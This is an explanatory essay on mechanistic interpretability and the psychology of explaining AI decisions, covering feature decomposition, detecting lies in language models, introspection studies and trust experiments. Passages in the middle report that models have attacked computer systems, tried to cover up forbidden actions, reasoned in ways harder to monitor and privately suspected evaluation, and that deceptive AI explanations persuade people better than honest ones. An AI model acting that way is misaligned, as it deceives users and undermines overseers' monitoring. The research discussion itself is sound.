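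A network's activations alone do not determine which patterns they are made of. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 2. The pair (2, 2) could be two units of the pattern (1, 1), or two units of (1, 0) plus two units of (0, 1). Both descriptions are correct, but an autoencoder's training favours the first because it uses one pattern instead of two. Anyone who uses an autoencoder therefore assumes that few features are active at once and that their patterns simply add together, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Users of some versions also assume that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important.

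A feature's name is only a hypothesis until researchers test it by intervening on the feature. They can set the bridge entry to zero, or make it much larger, and check whether the model's output changes as they would expect from the name.

### Whether a network has one correct set of parts

Researchers choose how many features the autoencoder lists, and their choice affects which features they find. A short list might contain one feature for dogs, while a longer list might contain separate features for poodles, huskies and terriers. This is called *feature splitting*, and researchers have no principled way of deciding which list is right. Many consider it a serious problem because they assume that each network has a single true set of features that a good enough tool would find.

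Williams and colleagues question the assumption that there is one correct way to decompose a neural network. A biologist can treat a brain cell's firing as one simple activity within a larger mechanism, or as a mechanism itself, in which channels in the cell's membrane open and close. Neither description is more mechanistic or more real than the other. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the decomposition that best supports understanding, prediction and intervention for their purpose, a view that philosophers call *explanatory pluralism*. An engineer who wants a model to stop discussing dogs would choose a single feature for dogs, while one who wants to know why it mistakes huskies for wolves would need separate features for breeds.

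Pluralism is easy to accept here because the breeds fit inside the category of dogs, but it is harder when two decompositions cut across each other. Suppose one autoencoder finds features for dogs and cats, while another finds features for indoor and outdoor animals. Both could be useful, just as a census can divide the same population by age or by income. But each also implies predictions about what will happen when researchers silence a feature, and if a prediction fails, researchers cannot excuse the failure by appealing to their purposes.

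Cammarata, who doubts that superposition is real, found something like feature splitting in networks' own neurons. Among image models that differed up to 300-fold in size, the smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This level of detail is a fact about each network rather than a researcher's choice. If Cammarata is right that neurons are a network's natural parts, some decompositions are better justified than others. But the estimate that about 90% of neuron responses in one language model have a single main job depends on what counts as a single job. Someone has to decide, for example, whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing or two. Cammarata thinks the answer matters little, and that the important question is why a neuron responds to both.

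### One explanation underneath, or many

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions its explanations must meet. The pen and metal rod examples are theirs.

| Condition | What it requires | An explanation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It concerns the network, not the software around it | "The chatbot got the sum right because it has a calculator" |
| Ontic | The things it mentions really exist | "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" |
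| Causal-mechanistic | It gives every step from cause to effect | "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" |
| Falsifiable | Some observation could prove it wrong | "The network used whatever method suited it" |

Hempel would have accepted the explanation of why the heated rod expands, because it derives the expansion from a law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation of how heat causes the expansion, which is that the atoms vibrate more vigorously and so move further apart.

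They also distinguish two ways in which an explanation can match a network. It is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that it also gives the same intermediate values at every layer. Suppose a network multiplies numbers by 6 by doubling them and then tripling the result, so that 5 becomes 10 and then 30. An explanation that says the network triples and then doubles will predict every output correctly, but it gives an intermediate value of 15 where the network has 10, so it is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful.

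A pluralist could agree so far, but not with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further claim that every network that has learned to handle new cases contains a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, stated in terms of the features it has learned. They call this the *ur-explanation* and consider other explanations better or worse approximations of it. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories were far from true. They reason that, similarly, a network that predicts new cases well has probably learned something true about the world, and an explanation that predicts the network's activations at every layer has probably captured how the network works.

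This is a good reason to think that a successful explanation is roughly true, but it doesn't follow that only one explanation can be true. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, or by the motion of its molecules. Both descriptions predict the gas's behavior extremely well, and the success of either would be a miracle if it were false.

There is only one complete record of the arithmetic a network performs on a given input. That record passes the test of explanatory faithfulness perfectly, because it matches every activation exactly, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that it explains very little. To do better, researchers have to leave things out, and what they can leave out depends on what they want to know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this too, noting that someone who has to guarantee the safety of a critical system needs a more precise explanation than someone who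 only wants to adjust a model's outputs.

The two positions are therefore mostly compatible. A researcher's purpose determines the right level of detail, and the facts about the network determine whether an explanation at that level is true. The positions still lead to different judgements when two laboratories publish different lists of features for the same model. A pluralist will ask what each list is for and whether its predictions hold up, and may accept both. Someone who believes in a single fundamental explanation will conclude that at least one list is inaccurate and that the laboratories need a better autoencoder. The pluralist's response is better when one list is simply more detailed than the other. If the lists predict different results from the same intervention, the laboratories can test the predictions by carrying it out.

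Either way, the search could fail if networks rely on ideas that people cannot grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these *alien concepts*. They conjecture that a network has few important ones, and that people could understand most of what matters in it given enough time and good explanations. They ask others to prove or refute this.

### Two meanings of "feature"

A "Golden Gate Bridge feature" can mean a pattern of activations that represents the bridge, or the bridge itself. Philosophers of mind call the pattern the *vehicle* of the representation, because it carries the meaning, and call what it represents the *content*. For example, the word "bridge" is a vehicle, and its content is a structure that people drive across. Williams and colleagues find that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both vehicle and content without saying which they mean.

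Separating content from vehicle lets researchers ask whether a language model represents facts about its user, such as age or nationality, separately from whether it does so with single neurons or with patterns across many. Much of the dispute over tangled neurons concerns how contents correspond to vehicles. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it had two unrelated contents, although each step in its development makes sense.

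Explaining what gives a vehicle its content is harder. A pattern that appears whenever a model reads about cats might represent cats, pets or furry things. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for a pattern to represent something, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt. Suppose researchers suspect that a pattern represents the fact that a text is in French.

- *Information*: the pattern must be correlated with French text, so that a simple classifier called a *probe* can tell from the activations whether the text is French.
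- *Use*: the model must rely on that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at tasks that depend on the language.
- *Misrepresentation*: the pattern must be able to be wrong. If researchers copy it into the activations for an English text, the model should become more likely to treat the text as French.

Probes test only the first condition, so they can mislead. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah, another early researcher in the field, found an image network in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve, and the example became standard evidence for superposition. The information was in those neurons, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron retrieves it.

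### When a false answer is a lie

Many researchers hope to catch a deceptive model by looking at its activations, which requires knowing what counts as deception. On the standard philosophical definitions, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to believe something false, and to lie is to assert something false that one does not believe. For example, a footballer who feints deceives an opponent without lying, and a novelist writes falsehoods without lying or deceiving.

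Whether a chatbot's false statement is a lie depends on the model's internal states and the context. For example, a lender's chatbot might tell an applicant that her application is still under review when the lender has refused it. The chatbot may have an out-of-date record, or the applicant may have asked it to rehearse a phone call with her. It may have produced the sentence only because similar conversations in its training data usually contained it. Or it may represent the refusal and be trying to keep her from finding out, which is the only one of these cases in which it is lying.

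Researchers could avoid the problem by calling any output deceptive if it predictably misleads people. A regulator might prefer that definition, since the applicant suffers the same harm either way. But Williams and colleagues point out that this definition leaves nothing for researchers to find inside the model. A detector that works on activations needs the richer definition, which requires something like beliefs and intentions. Whether language models have those is highly controversial.

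Several teams have looked for beliefs inside language models. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell showed that a probe could often classify statements as true or false from a model's activations, and titled their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that existing probes generalized poorly to new kinds of statement, and that a state carrying information about truth is not a belief unless the system uses it to guide its behaviour. Williams and colleagues report that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new sets of statements to address the first problem and intervened on the activations to address the second. Levinstein and Herrmann later proposed four criteria for belief, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

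A perfect detector of a model's beliefs would not be enough to detect lies, because a model writing a novel may represent its sentences as false without lying. A lie also requires an assertion, and deception requires an intention, so researchers would need separate tests for these. The content of a representation doesn't show whether it is part of a belief or an intention. For example, a pattern that means "the house is on fire" could be part of a belief that the house is on fire or of a plan to set it on fire.

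Developers would then have to decide which concealment to remove. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms in a model. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, one withholds the home addresses of public figures, and one responds to a report of chest pain by referring the person to emergency care instead of offering a diagnosis. They worry that a detector would flag all three, and suggest asking ethical questions, such as whether the person has a right to the information. The standard definition of deception already helps distinguish some cases, because it requires causing a false belief. A model that openly declines to give out an address causes none, so a detector that flags it is detecting secrecy rather than deception.

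### Whether philosophy has changed any experiments

Williams and colleagues answer three objections to involving philosophers in this research: that philosophy is armchair speculation, that it moves too slowly for a field whose models change every few months, and that researchers can do their own thinking. They concede that purely abstract argument is of little use, but reply that much contemporary philosophy engages closely with experimental findings and that some philosophers have tried to replicate interpretability studies. They add that researchers who work without philosophers risk reinventing old distinctions. The best reply, though, is to point to an experiment that researchers ran differently because of a philosopher.

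One example is *causal abstraction*, a method for testing whether a simple description of a computation fits a complicated network. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third. Researchers run it on 1, 2 and 3, for which the first sum should be 3 and the answer 6, and then on 4, 5 and 6, for which the first sum should be 9 and the answer 15. Then they run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the activations that supposedly hold the first sum with those from the 4, 5 and 6 run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12.

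This is an intervention much like those Woodward describes, and papers on causal abstraction cite him, along with Lewis, Salmon and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The citations show that researchers used these ideas, but the method might have looked the same without the philosophers, especially since Pearl's mathematics of causation was already familiar in computer science.

Research on introspection provides better evidence. Early studies asked language models about themselves and measured how often the answers were correct. The philosopher Robert Long objected in 2023 that a model's training data contains a good deal of information about similar systems, so the model could answer correctly without any access to its own states. He then worked with machine-learning researchers on a test that controls for this. They trained a second model on the original model's outputs and tested whether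 the original predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did.

Philosophical distinctions have also changed how researchers can interpret a result. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which Jack Lindsey inserted a pattern into a model's activations and tested whether the model detected it. In 2026 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald distinguished detecting a change from identifying what the inserted pattern means. According to Williams and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald showed that Lindsey's experiments were evidence only of detection.

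In the studies of belief and introspection, an objection led to a specific change in an experiment within a year or two. That is fast for philosophy, but long enough for a new generation of models to arrive. Williams and colleagues chose the cases to support their argument, and they admit that most interpretability research still proceeds without philosophers. No one can know whether other researchers would soon have thought of the same controls. Checking for alternative explanations is ordinary scientific practice, and the philosophers contributed by knowing which ones to check.

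### Judging explanations that are not complete

In 2025 Amodei wrote of building something like a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted much of its effort to research it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives several reasons for the shift. Models increasingly reason without writing their thoughts down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

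Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. Neither change proves that a complete account is impossible. Two months before Anthropic's announcement, Cammarata thought the prospects for understanding networks might be far better than researchers had feared.

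The change affects how researchers should judge an explanation. A team that wants a complete account can ask how much of the network it has covered, while an investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a server needs a correct answer to that one question and can ignore most of the network. Using different standards for different purposes is pluralism in practice. Lindsey also describes new work on models' thinking at different levels of abstraction.

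The new standard has to cover methods such as Anthropic's, which translates activations into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and report cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say", that it was being evaluated. The method's training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activations. This provides evidence that the activations carry the information described, which is Harding's first condition, but not that Claude uses that information, as the word "believed" implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts.

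How much of this checking is necessary depends on how the result will be used. An alarm that alerts staff when a model seems to suspect a test needs only a signal that carries information about that suspicion, and its operators can judge it by counting missed cases and false alarms. An investigator who reports that a model attacked a server because it took the server for a simulation is making a causal claim. To support it, the investigator has to alter the model's representation of the server as a simulation and see whether the model still attacks.

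Many of the newer tools fall outside Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition because they don't trace every step from input to output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say explicitly that "mechanistic" is not a term of praise and that other approaches may be just as useful. Ayonrinde has since led work on one such tool, an improved way of reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation (Ayonrinde and Lindsey 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). Ayonrinde and Lindsey test whether it finds the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning.

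Usefulness is a risky standard because researchers can measure it only on the cases they have. Lindsey's team already runs monitors based on translated activations, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A monitor that has caught every known case of misbehaviour may be detecting something that merely accompanied those cases, as the sepsis models detected hospital workflow. To find out, researchers would have to change the suspected cause while keeping everything else the same, which requires knowing where it is in the network.

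## Laboratory studies of how people explain things to one another

An engineer who knew exactly which part of a lender's neural network caused a refusal would still have to decide what to tell the applicant. People make this kind of choice whenever they explain something, and psychologists have studied how they do it for more than fifty years. Miller reviewed over 250 publications and drew out four findings that he believed most AI researchers didn't know. People explain why one thing happened rather than another, mention only a few of the causes, prefer causes to statistics, and adapt what they say to the listener. Much of the evidence comes from volunteers who read short stories about human affairs, so turning any of these findings into a rule for software requires further argument.

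### Contrast

Lipton argued from examples that an explanation compares what happened with a foil, and psychologists have since observed people making such comparisons. In 2017 Chin-Parker and Cantelon showed participants robots from different categories. They asked one group to describe the robots and another to explain why each belonged to its category. The group describing the robots mentioned more features overall, while the group explaining concentrated on the features that distinguished the categories.

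In the same year, Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they watched two balls collide near a gate. When participants judged what the collision had caused, their eyes followed the path one ball would have taken if the two had not collided. They were imagining what would have happened without the cause, as in a counterfactual explanation, rather than comparing the result with a foil.

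Neither experiment shows that everyone who asks "why?" has a foil in mind. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber hold that curious people often want the whole story of how something came about, and that people ask contrastive questions mainly when something surprises them, as a refusal probably surprises most applicants.

Miller advises designers to find the foil, the alternative the user has in mind, and explain only how the actual result differs from it. He imagines a program that identifies insects and spiders. If a user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", it should answer that the animal has eight legs, not six, without mentioning eyes or wings. People often don't state the foil, and Miller suggests that a program could then compare the case with a normal one. A patient diagnosed with glaucoma, for example, would learn how she differs from a typical person without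 it. In the loan example, the normal case would be the average applicant, and the letter should make that comparison clear.

### Selection

Even a contrast usually leaves several causes to choose from. In one study, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about a Mr Jones, who dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. In one version Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had taken his normal route but left early. Participants then completed a sentence beginning "if only", as his family might. They tended to wish he had taken his normal route in the first version and left on time in the second. Participants who instead imagined themselves in the teenager's family more often wished the teenager had acted differently.

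Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed in 1986 that people identify whatever was abnormal as "the" cause of an event, given what the speaker and listener both know. Miller illustrates the idea with the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. The explosion required both faulty seals and oxygen in the air, but oxygen is present at every launch, so people cite the seals as the cause.

"Abnormal" can mean forbidden as well as rare. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann described a department where only administrative assistants may take pens from the cupboard. A professor and an assistant take one each, and the pens run out. Participants gave the professor a causal rating more than three times as high as the assistant's. The gap nearly disappeared when the outcome was good, as when a doctor and an intern who lacked permission both signed for a drug and the double dose cured the patient. Hilton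 explains this by suggesting that people take "cause" to mean something like "responsible".

People also like explanations with few causes. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall gave participants a story about Cheryl, who has gained weight and feels tired and sick. Participants preferred the explanation that she is pregnant to one in which she has stopped exercising and has both mononucleosis and a stomach virus.

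Miller concluded that a program should give one or two causes, chosen partly by abnormality, intention and the person's control over them, and not only by their size. This would often help the applicant. But her two missed payments and the lender's cut-off of 3 were both necessary for the refusal. The pen experiment suggests that a program that copied human habits would cite the missed payments, because missing a payment breaks a rule, and treat the cut-off as background. That would suit the lender but wouldn't help an applicant who thinks the cut-off is too high.

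People may also learn less from a short explanation. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in how accurate they were and how many of the underlying causes they included, then tested how well people understood the recommender. People learned most from explanations that were both accurate and complete, though these took more effort to follow. Accurate explanations that left a lot out were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification.

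### Causes and probabilities

In the story of Cheryl, participants may have chosen pregnancy because they thought it more likely than three separate conditions at once, rather than because it was simpler. Tania Lombrozo separated the two possibilities in 2007 by using invented alien diseases, about which nobody had prior beliefs. An alien had two symptoms, which participants could explain with one disease that causes both or two diseases that cause one each.

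Some participants also learned how common each disease was. Suppose the single disease affects 1 alien in 1,000, while each of the other two affects 1 in 20. If the two are independent, 1 in 400 aliens (1/20 × 1/20) will have both, so the complicated explanation is two and a half times as likely as the simple one. Lombrozo found that people still leaned towards the simple explanation in cases like this, and most chose the complicated one only when it was much more likely. The bias shrank when she told them directly how often the two diseases occurred together. People who chose an improbable simple explanation also tended to overestimate how common the single disease was.

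Miller sums up this part of the literature as "probabilities probably don't matter", which overstates Lombrozo's results. Her participants used probabilities but gave them too little weight, and they did better when someone else had done the multiplication, which a program can easily do.

Miller's narrower claim, that a statistic makes a poor explanation, has better support. A student who asks why she got 50% on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students did. Sandeep Prasada and Elaine Dillingham found a similar pattern when people judged explanations that appeal to what kind of thing something is. "Because it's a bee" is a reasonable answer to why a queen bee has a stinger, but a bad answer to why she has a dot of paint on her back. Almost all domesticated queens have the dot, but beekeepers put it there.

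It follows that an explanation should give causes and not just correlations. "People with your record often default" would leave the applicant wondering what that has to do with her. But machine-learning models are built from correlations, so a correlation is sometimes the honest answer. When the user of Miller's imaginary program asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". An answer about spider anatomy would have been more satisfying, but the program's makers would have had to invent a connection between that answer and the program's behaviour.

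### Reasons

People explain intentional behaviour differently from everything else. Bertram Malle distinguishes *reasons*, the beliefs and desires on which someone acted, from mere causes. We ask what a woman's reasons were for choosing a book, but if she falls, we ask what caused it. The wording of a reason can also suggest whether the speaker shares the person's belief. "She went back because the key is in the house" suggests that the speaker agrees about the key, while "because she thinks the key is in the house" leaves room for doubt.

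People readily attribute intentions to things without minds. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed participants a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box with a door. Nearly all described characters who chased, bullied or protected one another. Moral judgement also affects whether people call an act intentional. Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who started a profitable programme and said he didn't care about its effect on the environment. Of those told that the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally, while only 23% of those told that it helped the environment said he had helped it intentionally.

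Miller recommends Malle's scheme for software that pursues goals. A rescue robot, for example, can truthfully explain that it turned back to recharge. Joost Broekens and colleagues tested such explanations and found that stating the goal worked best when a single action would achieve it, while explanations of longer sequences also needed to include the next step. The lender's formula has no goals or beliefs, so a letter saying that "the system felt you were a risk" would be false, even though it would fit the way people naturally explain behaviour. It might also lead the applicant to argue against an opinion that doesn't exist.

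### Conversation

In 1990 Hilton argued that explaining is a kind of conversation and follows the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative talk. Speakers should say only what they have grounds to believe, say as much as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear. In particular, they should not explain what the listener already knows.

Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people fit their explanations to what the listener already knows. Participants all read the same police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a fight at school. Each then explained the assault to a partner, who was really one of the researchers. Some believed that the partner already knew about George's character, and others that the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to explain the assault by whichever of the two they thought the partner didn't know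 about.

Listeners also rely on these rules. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student, David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also read irrelevant facts about him. Those participants made less extreme predictions, giving higher grades to the David who studied 3 hours and lower grades to the one who studied 31. In a follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the facts had been picked at random from a file on David, and the effect disappeared. Participants had apparently assumed that nobody would mention a fact unless it mattered.

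Both studies are relevant to the loan. By Grice's rules, an applicant who is told only about her income is entitled to conclude that nothing else needed mentioning. If the lender instead sends her a chart of 40 inputs, most with a tiny effect, she might reasonably assume that all 40 mattered.

Miller advises that a system should explain things interactively and keep track of what the user already knows. Around 1990, Alison Cawsey built a system that did this. It explained complicated subjects such as electronic circuits, asked users what they knew, and handled interruptions. The idea was good, but the evidence for it was anecdotal and came from a handful of people.

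### The feeling of understanding

This research helps to predict which explanations people will give and accept. But people can accept an explanation without understanding more, and they are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood everyday devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The students' ratings fell after they had to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The drop was much smaller or absent for capital cities, film plots and procedures such as baking biscuits, so the students were not just overconfident about everything. One likely reason for the illusion is that people mistake seeing a device's parts for knowing how they work.

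Later studies have replicated the main result, but not every finding that extended it. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain how political policies would work. Participants then rated their own understanding lower, and their opinions became more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio tried to reproduce these results in 2021 with more than 1,000 people. Participants again rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before.

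The illusion also appears with AI explanations. Michael Chromik and colleagues showed people without technical training how much each input had contributed to a model's individual predictions, first in a supervised study with 40 participants and then online with 107. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarizes the result: people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test on the model's behaviour. Similarly, the applicant might see a chart explaining her own refusal and mistakenly believe that she knew how the lender treats everyone.

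### Empty reasons

People can also accept an explanation that contains no information. For their 1978 article *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had experimenters ask people at a university photocopier to let them go first. Some experimenters gave no reason, some gave a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and others gave an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). A request counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

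| Reason given | Agreed to a small request | Agreed to a large request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

For a small request, an empty reason worked as well as a real one, but for a large request it had no effect. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the form of a request without attending to its content, unless the request is demanding enough to make them think about it. Popular accounts tend to leave out the result for large requests. A 2024 post on a statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, criticizes a news story for promising that the right word "can make you 50% more influential".

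The groups were also small. Each small-request group had about 15 people, so the rise from 60% to 93% means 14 people agreed instead of 9. When Valerie Folkes repeated the procedure in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), the content of the reason did make a difference. In the first of her four studies, which had 82 participants, people agreed less often when the reason was within the asker's control than when it was not.

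Experiments with AI explanations have had equally mixed results. Malin Eiband and colleagues found that an empty explanation raised trust in a program recommending healthy food as much as a real one did. Mahsan Nourani and colleagues found a clear difference between the effects of meaningful and meaningless highlighting of images. Bingjie Liu found that empty explanations increased trust only when people believed they came from a human. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding an explanation to a highly accurate classifier lowered trust.

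Shymanski and colleagues measured learning as well as satisfaction. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for various imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each practice question, one group received useful explanations, such as that a person with a long life ahead should file later to get higher monthly payments. A second group read only that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", and a third got no explanation. On a later test without help, the first group's answers were wrong by an average of 2.5 years, the second's by 3.1 and the third's by 2.9. The useful explanations clearly worked better than the empty ones. Their advantage over no explanation was statistically significant for the bonuses people earned but not for the size of their errors.

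People liked the AI equally whether its explanations were useful or empty, which is a good reason not to judge explanations by satisfaction surveys alone. But empty explanations didn't make people any more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation did, contrary to what Shymanski and colleagues had predicted from Langer's work. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since people who felt better prepared by the practice tended to make smaller errors.

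### From people to machines

In his review, Miller argues that people will expect software to explain itself the way people do, and that software should therefore follow the same principles. It is plausible that people will expect this, given how easily Heider and Simmel's participants saw triangles as characters. Whether software should follow those principles depends on what the explanation is for.

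The argument works best for someone like the applicant, who has no technical training and is asking about a single decision. She will read the lender's letter by the ordinary rules of conversation, whether or not the lender has thought about them. If the letter doesn't address her foil (the outcome she is comparing the decision with) or makes the main factor hard to find, it will mislead her even if every sentence is true. The lender can use findings from psychology to get a true message across to her.

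Imitating human explanation works worst for engineers. A rule that favours abnormal causes would leave out a cause that everyone takes for granted, such as the way the software records postponed payments, even though that may be what has gone wrong. People also tend to overlook exceptions when they explain things, and exceptions are what someone looking for bugs needs to find. Joseph Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder asked some people to explain why examples belonged to their categories while learning to sort them, and asked others only to think aloud. The explainers did better on examples that fitted the pattern and worse on exceptions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a more general test, which is to specify the decision that an explanation should serve and measure how much the explanation could improve it. The paper demonstrates this test on people judging texts with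 AI help and on researchers using mechanistic interpretability to look for threats in a model.

A worse problem arises when the explainer wants to win the listener's trust. Miller's review observes that a less likely but more convincing explanation may then work better than the true one. This is an accurate description of how people behave, but it would be alarming advice to a lender. People more readily accept an explanation that is simple, gives a clear cause and fits what they already believe, and a false explanation can do all three. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) states its finding in its title. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) found that explanations can mislead people even without any intent to deceive. Its experimenters took a system that answers questions about pictures and secretly gave it only black-and-white versions,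 so that it struggled with questions about colour. Explanations did not help people notice the handicap, and generally made them think the system was more capable than they otherwise would have.

A lender can use the psychological findings to choose which true statements about the formula to present and in what order, but not to determine whether a statement is true.

### Evidence instead of recommendations

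Miller later changed his mind about what explanations should support. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two friends who are both good at making decisions. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster, though the studies above suggest that a show of hands is weak evidence. Miller argues that explainable AI has been building systems that act like Bluster. Even a contrastive explanation, the first recommendation of his own review, only gives reasons to accept the machine's answer over the alternatives.

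Miller calls the alternative *evaluative AI*. The program might show a doctor examining a patch of skin that three of seven possible diagnoses are worth considering. When the doctor picks one, the program might show that the patch's colour and location support it but its asymmetric shape counts against it. The program would not necessarily indicate which diagnosis is most likely. Miller bases this on research into how experts decide. In Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who stuck to their first idea did badly, and those who stayed open to every possibility did not do much better. The best trainees quickly formed a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

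Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled test of the proposal. They measured evidence by comparing how often a fact occurs when a hypothesis is true and when it is false:

Weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the fact if it is false)

Suppose 60% of cheap houses are old, but only 20% of other houses are. The fact that a house is old then gives the hypothesis that it is cheap a weight of log (0.6 ÷ 0.2) = log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it.

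The 302 participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, a second saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
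| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Evidence on all three prices gave the best score and took no longer to use. But the margin was small, and the experiment suited the method because Le and colleagues had chosen houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them. If the AI were right on 90 houses in 100 and people behaved the same way, those who saw predictions would wrongly reject about 16 good answers and accept 7 bad ones, making 23 mistakes. Those who saw all the evidence would wrongly reject 22 and accept 5, making 27. At these rates, withholding the prediction reduces such mistakes only if the AI is right less than about 76% of the time. People may behave differently with a more accurate system, though.

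In a second experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who received recommendations, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, and people who had no AI. Exploring the evidence took 48 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for a plain recommendation.

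The groups did differ in how much evidence people required before they said that a theme was present. Recommendations lowered this threshold, most of all when they came with explanations. People who explored the evidence kept about the same threshold as those without AI. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, and point out that in a criminal investigation it would mean more false accusations. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no less affected. Whether the shift is harmful depends on the task, though. Participants without AI were reluctant to say that a theme was present, so recommendations moved people towards a neutral threshold, which might be an improvement for a doctor screening for cancer.

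Miller limits the proposal to fairly important decisions that people have time to think about, and admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Emergency medicine falls outside those limits. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 clinicians judged which treatments each simulated trauma patient needed. They were more likely to be right when AI gave them both information and a recommendation than when they had no AI support.

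Withholding the recommendation also doesn't protect people from misleading evidence. For one expensive house in Le's study, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and every participant who saw it chose medium. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose letting people challenge the evidence. Several models, drawing on different sources and styles of reasoning, would argue over the hypotheses in a formal system where people can contest each step. So far this is a research agenda, and people would still need to know something about houses to dispute the evidence in a case like Le's.

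## Experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions

In most experiments on AI advice, a system recommends an answer and a person accepts or overrules it, which is the arrangement Miller criticized. Researchers also give some participants an explanation and see what changes. Many have measured trust, usually by asking people to rate it, but trust can rise without people's decisions improving.

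### More trust and the same score

Suppose a loan officer must approve or refuse 100 applications, and an AI recommends the right decision for 80 of them. The officer accepts 72 of the 80 right recommendations (90%) and 14 of the 20 wrong ones (70%). She overrules the other 6 wrong ones and so gets those right, because there are only two possible decisions. In total, she decides 72 + 6 = 78 applications correctly.

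The lender then adds explanations, which make her more likely to agree. She accepts 76 of the 80 right recommendations (95%) and 18 of the 20 wrong ones (90%), and overrules the other 2 wrong ones. Her score is 76 + 2 = 78. She accepts 94 recommendations instead of 86, and she would probably say in a survey that she trusts the AI more. But her decisions are no better, and she could have scored 80 by accepting everything.

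The same change in her behaviour would have a different effect if the AI were more or less accurate.

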